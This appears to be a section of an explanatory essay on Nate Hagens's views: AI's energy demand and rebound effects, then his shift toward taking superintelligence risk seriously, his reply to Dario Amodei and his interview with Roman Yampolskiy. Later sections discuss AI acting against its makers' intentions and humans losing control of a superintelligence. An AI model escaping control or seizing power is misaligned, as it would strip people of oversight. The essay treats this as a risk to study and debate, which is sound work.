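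Spencer and Singh put this extra income into the IEA's energy models for each major economy. In the results, world energy demand in 2035 was 0.9 to 2.6 per cent higher, an increase of 6 to 19 exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is about 278 TWh, and the upper figure is roughly what Japan uses in a year. The IEA's summary page, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the increase at 1 to 4 per cent, which looks like the rounded range for GDP.

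These numbers support Hagens's ranking of the effects. In the IEA's highest scenario, data centres use 1,637 TWh in 2035, or 5.9 EJ, about the same as the lowest estimate for growth. The comparison somewhat favours him, because the growth estimate includes the fuel that power stations burn, while the data-centre figure includes only electricity. A gas plant burns about two units of fuel for each unit of electricity it generates.

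In the model, each additional 1 per cent of GDP brings about 0.7 per cent more energy demand, which is also close to Hagens's three-quarters rule. How much growth AI will cause remains uncertain. The OECD assumed that companies adopt AI at a medium pace and that the technology keeps improving in line with current trends. Spencer and Singh also mention a scenario by Korinek and Suh (2024) in which AGI raises growth to 18 per cent a year. By Hagens's rule, energy use would then double in about six years.

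Even the modest version raises energy demand. Demand in rich countries is on course to fall while their economies grow, but in the high case AI cancels that fall. In poorer countries, demand rises by 16 per cent instead of 13. But the IEA finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than the AI boost, so governments could offset it.

Hagens reads the stock market as a sign of much faster growth. In March 2024 Nvidia was worth more than all the energy companies in the S&P 500 index combined, and he argued that only a huge rise in the use of AI, and therefore of energy, could justify its price. Spencer and Singh looked at how energy shares had moved since ChatGPT appeared. They found that shares in makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment had become more closely tied to AI, but that AI had not lifted the energy sector as a whole. Share prices are therefore poor evidence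 for Hagens's forecast, though investors may be wrong, as he suspects.

The institute went further than the IEA and concluded that growth from AI would almost certainly do more harm than AI's savings could offset. Its calculation uses a theory by the atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett, who holds that the world always uses about one exajoule of energy a year for every 5.5 trillion dollars of output it has ever produced. By this reasoning, each year's GDP permanently raises energy use because it adds to that total output. The accountancy firm PwC forecast that AI could add 15.7 trillion dollars to the economy by 2030, and the institute calculated that this would require another 739 TWh a year.

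Recent data don't fit the theory well. World output is roughly 100 trillion dollars a year. By Garrett's ratio, that should raise energy use by about 18 EJ, or nearly 3 per cent, but energy use rose by only 1.3 per cent in 2025.

The institute also made a tenfold error when it converted energy into emissions. At its rate of 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 739 TWh produces 296 million tonnes, not the 29.6 million it reports. Even the corrected amount is far below the savings it thinks possible. By its own optimistic estimate, AI could cut world greenhouse gas emissions by 4 per cent, or around 2 billion tonnes, through better concrete and less wasted food. On Garrett's theory, the extra emissions would build up over the years and could overtake the savings, but the institute didn't calculate when.

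### What AI could save

Spencer and Singh estimate that existing uses of AI could save 13.5 EJ a year by 2035 if companies and households adopted them widely. That is about 3 per cent of the energy final users consume today. Industry accounts for 8 EJ of the savings. In Brazil, for example, an AI tool predicts conditions inside a blast furnace so that operators need less fuel and material. In transport, Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of an earlier IEA report, gives fuel savings of 2 to 10 per cent when AI guides drivers and 10 to 20 per cent for autonomous trucks. In the power sector, a better forecasting model in Chile has helped the grid use more wind energy and waste less.

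If emissions fell in proportion to energy use, a 3 per cent saving would avoid just over a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes in 2035, so AI could avoid about three times as much as data centres cause.

The savings also don't depend on building ever larger models. Spencer and Singh point out that the specialised models used in factories and power grids typically need many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest general-purpose ones. A country could adopt specialised models without building many data centres for general-purpose ones. The estimate also excludes future inventions, some of which might reduce mining. AI helped researchers at an American laboratory find a candidate battery material that could need about 70 per cent less lithium.

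But the 13.5 EJ is a potential, not a forecast. Spencer and Singh extrapolated it from well-documented individual cases, and say most successes so far have been individual cases. Reaching the full amount would require very high adoption within ten years. Energy companies name a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Many regulated utilities also earn a return on what they spend on equipment, so they have a reason to prefer new power lines to software that would make those lines unnecessary. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between the growth of data centres and the slower reforms needed to support them.

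The estimate also doesn't subtract rebound, which Spencer and Singh treat as a further uncertainty. With the 40 per cent rebound from the mining example, 13.5 EJ would fall to about 8 EJ.

### The net effect

The electricity that data centres use is the best measured of these quantities. Engineers have measured savings in particular factories and buildings, but the worldwide total is an extrapolation. Estimates of the growth effect come from models. There is evidence that oil and mining companies use AI, but not of how much more they extract because of it.

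Spencer and Singh don't combine their estimates into a net figure, because the parts differ too much in scope and certainty. A rough comparison still helps to test the "giant backfire effect" that Hagens predicted in 2025. If the extra energy use from economic growth counts as rebound against the full 13.5 EJ of savings, the rebound is 44 per cent on the low growth estimate and 141 per cent on the high one. Backfire, meaning a rebound above 100 per cent, is therefore possible, and it becomes more likely if adoption falls short, because the savings shrink. But the IEA's figures don't establish it, and they mix energy delivered to users with energy entering the whole system.

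The amounts are also smaller than the word "giant" suggests. If AI produced none of the savings, energy use would rise by about 23 EJ by 2035 under the high growth estimate and the highest data-centre scenario combined. That is 3 to 4 per cent of what the world uses now, or nearly three years of growth in energy use at the 2025 rate.

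## What does Hagens think of superintelligence and AI safety?

Hagens only gradually came to take seriously the danger that people might lose control of a superintelligent AI, which is separate from concerns about how much energy AI uses. He often says that he is no expert on AI.

### From seven risks to twenty

In episode 71 of The Great Simplification, in May 2023, Hagens apologised to Schmachtenberger for having thought that limits to growth were a bigger risk than AI. He said in his introduction to the episode that he had not come across the accelerant argument before.

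By January 2025, Hagens had listed seven large-scale risks from AI, ranging from greater inequality to superintelligence. The list appears in *Artificial Intelligence and the Lost Ark*, which summarises the 83rd of his solo talks, called Franklys. He also warned of concentrated power, a fragmented sense of reality, and what people lose when they hand creative work to machines. Most of these dangers require only the wide use of present-day AI.

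In Frankly 96, recorded four months later on 20 May 2025, Hagens still doubted that superintelligence would come. He said that if he was an expert in anything, it was in why AGI and superintelligence were unlikely. He thought AI was coming "probably slower than most people think", and expected a currency, bond or geopolitical crisis before superintelligence, though he said he didn't know.

Most of that talk was about how people would live with chatbots. He sorted people into eight types, from "the meek", who have no access to AI, to "the dissolved", who can't function without it. He most admired the "achievers", who use AI expertly but stop at 10 or 15 per cent. Dependence worried him partly because he expected the technology to falter, and he thought people who kept their practical skills would be better prepared "when AI breaks or stalls or fades".

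He then interviewed several people who fear that it won't. In June 2025 Connor Leahy, an AI developer who campaigns on the technology's risks, said on The Great Simplification (2025) that if a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources, he would expect it to win. In December Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, compared AI on The Great Simplification (2025) to an aeroplane without landing gear, whose engineers promise to build the gear in flight with an 80 per cent chance of success. He argued that no passenger would board, yet even optimists in the industry put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10 per cent.

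Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the social effects of technology, focused more on what people could do. He told The Great Simplification (2026) in March that people shut down when the number of risks overwhelms them, and that seeing the dangers clearly should help them choose a different course. The risks he listed included misuse, surveillance, lost livelihoods and concentrated power.

In May 2025 Hagens called AI a piece on the game board. By early 2026 he was calling it the queen, or at least a rook or bishop, and ranked it "almost up there with nuclear war" as a risk to society. On 1 September 2026 he interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, for The Great Simplification. In his introduction he called AI one piece of a larger puzzle but increasingly "a primary hurdle for more benign human futures". He told Yampolskiy that he liked using AI within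 limits but also wished nobody had invented it. He was preparing a monologue on twenty risks from AI, including loss of control.

Hagens still focuses on his older concerns. None of the thirteen episodes that The Great Simplification released between 16 October and 27 November 2026 was mainly about AI. In one of them, Frankly 166, he questioned whether AI could guide people through an economic contraction, because all the writing it was trained on was produced while fossil energy was abundant. After the American midterm elections, he said the essential work was avoiding nuclear war, protecting what remains of the biosphere, and helping society to bend without breaking.

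### The reply to Dario Amodei

Hagens gave his fullest account of AI in response to an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei published the essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI*, 2026). In it, he likens powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre and discusses five dangers: AI that acts against its makers' intentions, people who use it for mass harm, the seizure of power, economic disruption, and indirect effects that are hard to foresee.

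Hagens replied within about a week in Frankly 122. In the written version, *A Country of Geniuses* (Hagens, 2026), he welcomed Amodei's refusal to predict either utopia or apocalypse, then made five points he thought Amodei's essay had missed.

He began by pointing out that a country of geniuses would consume electricity, water, copper and much else, and he called Amodei's near-silence on this a "ginormous blind spot". Data centres used less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, so their total consumption is a weak argument for now. Hagens is more persuasive on local shortages. He expects trouble over permits, grid capacity and regional water supplies, and says data centre operators are already outbidding other users in some parts of the United States.

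He then argued that institutions are "the real alignment layer". In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the goals its makers or society intend. Hagens thinks the larger problem is aligning courts, regulators and companies with the public interest, because most harm in modern life comes from bad incentives, not a lack of intelligence. This explains misuse well, but if engineers can't control a machine they built, a well-run court can't either. Institutions can help with that danger only by stopping anyone from building such a machine.

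Third, he asked what AI is for. He quoted Dennis Meadows, a former guest and co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, who said that tools amplify the priorities of whoever holds them. Hagens argued that if progress means more production and extraction, AI will lead more efficiently to the same cliff.

The fourth point is in tension with this, because Hagens also rejects the idea that AI is a tool. Engineers create a modern AI model by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the answers improve, rather than by writing its rules line by line, and they only partly understand the result. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems are "grown, not built", and Hagens credits them with teaching him this. A grown system may have strange drives of its own, in which case giving society better goals would not be enough. Both points can be true, but they describe different dangers,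 and Hagens doesn't say which he thinks is greater.

Finally, he suggests that governments may no longer have a choice. He believes that the United States and other powers can't repair their finances by ordinary means and are therefore betting on AI to produce enough growth to carry their debts, though he labels this speculation.

Such a bet would be tempting because fast growth makes debt easier to sustain. Suppose a government owes a full year's GDP at 4 per cent interest. If the economy grows by 6 per cent a year in money terms, the government can run a deficit, before interest, of nearly 2 per cent of GDP without its debt rising relative to GDP. But the OECD projections that the IEA used imply that AI will add only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, and the bet pays off only if AI adds far more. Hagens also mentions competition with China, which could explain the same policy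 even if the government had no debt.

Hagens's summary of Amodei's essay is mostly fair, and both he and Futurism quote its warning that the world is "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. But Hagens describes the seizure of power as something another country might do, whereas Amodei says AI companies, including his own, might also do it. Some of the points Hagens adds are already in the essay. Amodei compares training a model to growing something, and he writes that AI risk became culturally polarised and therefore gridlocked, while Hagens presents polarisation as a future danger.

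### Growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year

Hagens's deeper objection is to the future Amodei hopes for. He says Amodei envisions GDP growing 10 to 20 per cent a year, and asks whether that is physically possible. In the spoken version, Hagens said such growth would mean "doubling every five to 10 years, even with efficiency gains".

That is too slow for output, which doubles in about seven years at 10 per cent growth and in just under four at 20 per cent. The figure does fit energy use, which by his three-quarters rule would double in 9.7 years at the lower growth rate and 5.1 years at the higher one.

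At the higher rate, energy use would grow sixtyfold in thirty years, from 17 trillion watts to about 1,000 trillion. Unless that energy came from sunlight or wind, the waste heat alone would warm the planet nearly as much as the carbon dioxide people have so far added to the air. So Hagens is right that such growth could not last many decades on Earth if energy use kept pace with it. But it could last several years, which is long enough for the dangers that Soares and Yampolskiy describe to arise.

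### Treaties, liability and restraint

Hagens wants governments to negotiate limits on AI as they did on nuclear weapons. He also raises liability rules, audits, and conditions on what public bodies buy. These proposals reflect his appeal for restraint, which he takes from Schmachtenberger's account of wisdom, and for measures of success that include ecological and psychological health as well as GDP.

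Hagens states these aims only in general terms. He doesn't say which systems a treaty should cover, how inspectors would check them, or what a developer should have to pay for. In Frankly 122 he asked which levers might slow AI down "without pretending we can freeze the world", and admitted that he had no answers. His advice to his audience was modest, given that he ranks the risk close to nuclear war. He told them to update their mental models and start talking about AI in terms of energy and materials.

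Liability can make a company more careful about accidents and fraud, because victims can sue afterwards. It protects much less against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company many times over, and not at all against one that leaves nobody to sue. For those cases, a regulator has to act beforehand by licensing developers or forbidding certain systems.

His older economic proposals, such as a tax on non-renewable resources, are more definite. The tax would make both computing and the resource extraction that computing assists more expensive, and a legislature could pass it without defining superintelligence. In his reply to Amodei, Hagens doesn't make this connection between his energy policy and his concern about AI.

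### Yampolskiy's permanent ban

Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that a pause is not enough and that nobody should ever build general superintelligence. He wants developers to train narrow systems for particular jobs instead, such as predicting how proteins fold, and leave people to decide how to use the results.

He bases this on the claim that control is impossible, because a controlled superintelligence could never make a serious mistake, even while it improved itself and met people trying to misuse it. He compares this to a perpetual motion machine, and says his estimate of a more than 99 per cent chance of extinction is just a way of expressing that impossibility. The Great Simplification's episode page, *Don’t Build Gods*, goes further and presents safe superintelligence as a mathematical impossibility.

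The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Well-tested laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but no comparable law rules out controlling a more intelligent system. Engineers also don't normally need perfection, since they design aircraft and power stations to survive some failures. Yampolskiy's best answer is that a superintelligence might not allow a second attempt, which is a strong reason for caution but doesn't prove that control is impossible.

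Hagens didn't dispute the claim, but he never endorsed a permanent ban as his own policy. He said that any halt would require the United States and China to negotiate together, and compared it to the agreement that banned CFCs. He also asked about "Goldilocks technology", his term for technology powerful enough to help but suited to the energy and social conditions ahead. Yampolskiy suggested narrow AI.

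Yampolskiy's ban would only partly satisfy Hagens. Software that finds oil from seismic surveys is a narrow system, so the ban would permit it, and the superorganism could keep using it to extract more oil. When Yampolskiy argued that superintelligence would either solve climate change or leave nobody to worry about it, Hagens called this "Dr. Strangelove logic". He also pointed out that if a company did control a superintelligence, a couple of people might control everything, which he considered only slightly better than extinction.

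The two men also differ on how hard an agreement would be. Because of the multipolar trap, Hagens expects no country to give up power by stopping alone. Yampolskiy replies that whoever builds superintelligence loses power too, so even a selfish government should refuse. If every government believed him, the trap would disappear, because none would see a reason to cheat. But a government will still see a reason if it thinks it can control the machine, or if it hopes to stop just short of superintelligence and keep the military advantage, especially since nobody knows exactly where that line is.

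If Hagens is right about debt, an agreement would be even harder to reach. A treaty could relieve Washington's fear that Beijing will get ahead, but it would do nothing about the deficit. Any government counting on AI for growth would have to give up that hope when it signed.

### Can physical limits stop AI?

Hagens asked Yampolskiy whether shortages of energy, metals and money might give people more time by causing an "AI winter", a period when investment dries up and progress slows. Yampolskiy accepted that resources are finite but thought AI was too close to human ability for those limits to matter. He added that the cost of using AI was falling rapidly.

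Hagens also expects AI to act as a "larger straw" that makes oil and minerals easier to extract, which is in tension with his view that shortages will stop AI. If it does, it will postpone those shortages. He could answer that they would still come, and that using up resources faster would make the eventual contraction steeper. That defends the Great Simplification as a long-term forecast, but not the claim that shortages will prevent superintelligence, which would only have to be built once before the contraction.

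A contraction would not necessarily cut power to the data centres, either. If world electricity supply fell by 30 per cent, the data centres of 2025 would need 2.4 per cent of what remained. Hagens says they already outbid other users, so households and factories would probably run short first. A government that regarded AI as essential to its security could also reserve power for it.

Scarcity could still limit AI development through finance and politics. Developers need investors to pay for each new generation of chips, and a bond crisis could cut off that money long before the electricity ran out. Hagens noted that Americans are increasingly opposing data centres because of electricity prices and water use, and thought this might make regulation possible. Yampolskiy welcomed the opposition but expected companies to build elsewhere.

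### How has the 2025 forecast fared?

Hagens's prediction that AI would come more slowly than most people thought has done badly. Eight months after he made it, Amodei wrote that AI was already doing most of Anthropic's coding, as Hagens noted in his reply. Amodei worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and each model helps build a better one. By September, Yampolskiy was saying on The Great Simplification that the leading companies said they were starting this process. He guessed that they would build general superintelligence in 2027, though he later said only that the loop could begin around then.

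Like Hagens, Bregman (2026) was an outsider who underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, he recalls that he too had listened to the sceptics, and now says events are five months ahead of the most frightening predictions.

Funding for AI hasn't run out either. By late October 2026, five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. But AI spending has left Alphabet and Meta paying out more cash than they take in, which gives some support to Hagens's worry about how companies finance AI.

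The physical bottlenecks he expected are real. Asianet Newsable, in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, reported in November 2026 that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were holding back data centres. So far these bottlenecks have slowed construction without stopping it, and the IEA still expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030.

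The other half of his forecast, that a crisis would come before superintelligence, looks better. War with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and according to The Great Simplification the world lost over two billion barrels of expected Middle Eastern oil production that year, or roughly 5 per cent of annual world output. The closure surely counts as a geopolitical dislocation, and superintelligence has not arrived. But companies kept investing in AI during the crisis, and oil exports through the strait were recovering by October. The currency or bond crisis has not happened, although Luke Gromen, a financial analyst who appeared on the podcast in November, thinks a deep depression or a currency reset is nearly unavoidable in the United States.

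In 2025 Hagens expected a crisis to come before superintelligence, but he gave no date and didn't say how severe it would have to be, so almost any serious shock before then would make him right. The more useful version of his forecast is that a shock would interrupt AI, and the Hormuz crisis did not interrupt it. He seems to have become less confident by 2026, when he raised resource limits with Yampolskiy as a "maybe optimistic angle".
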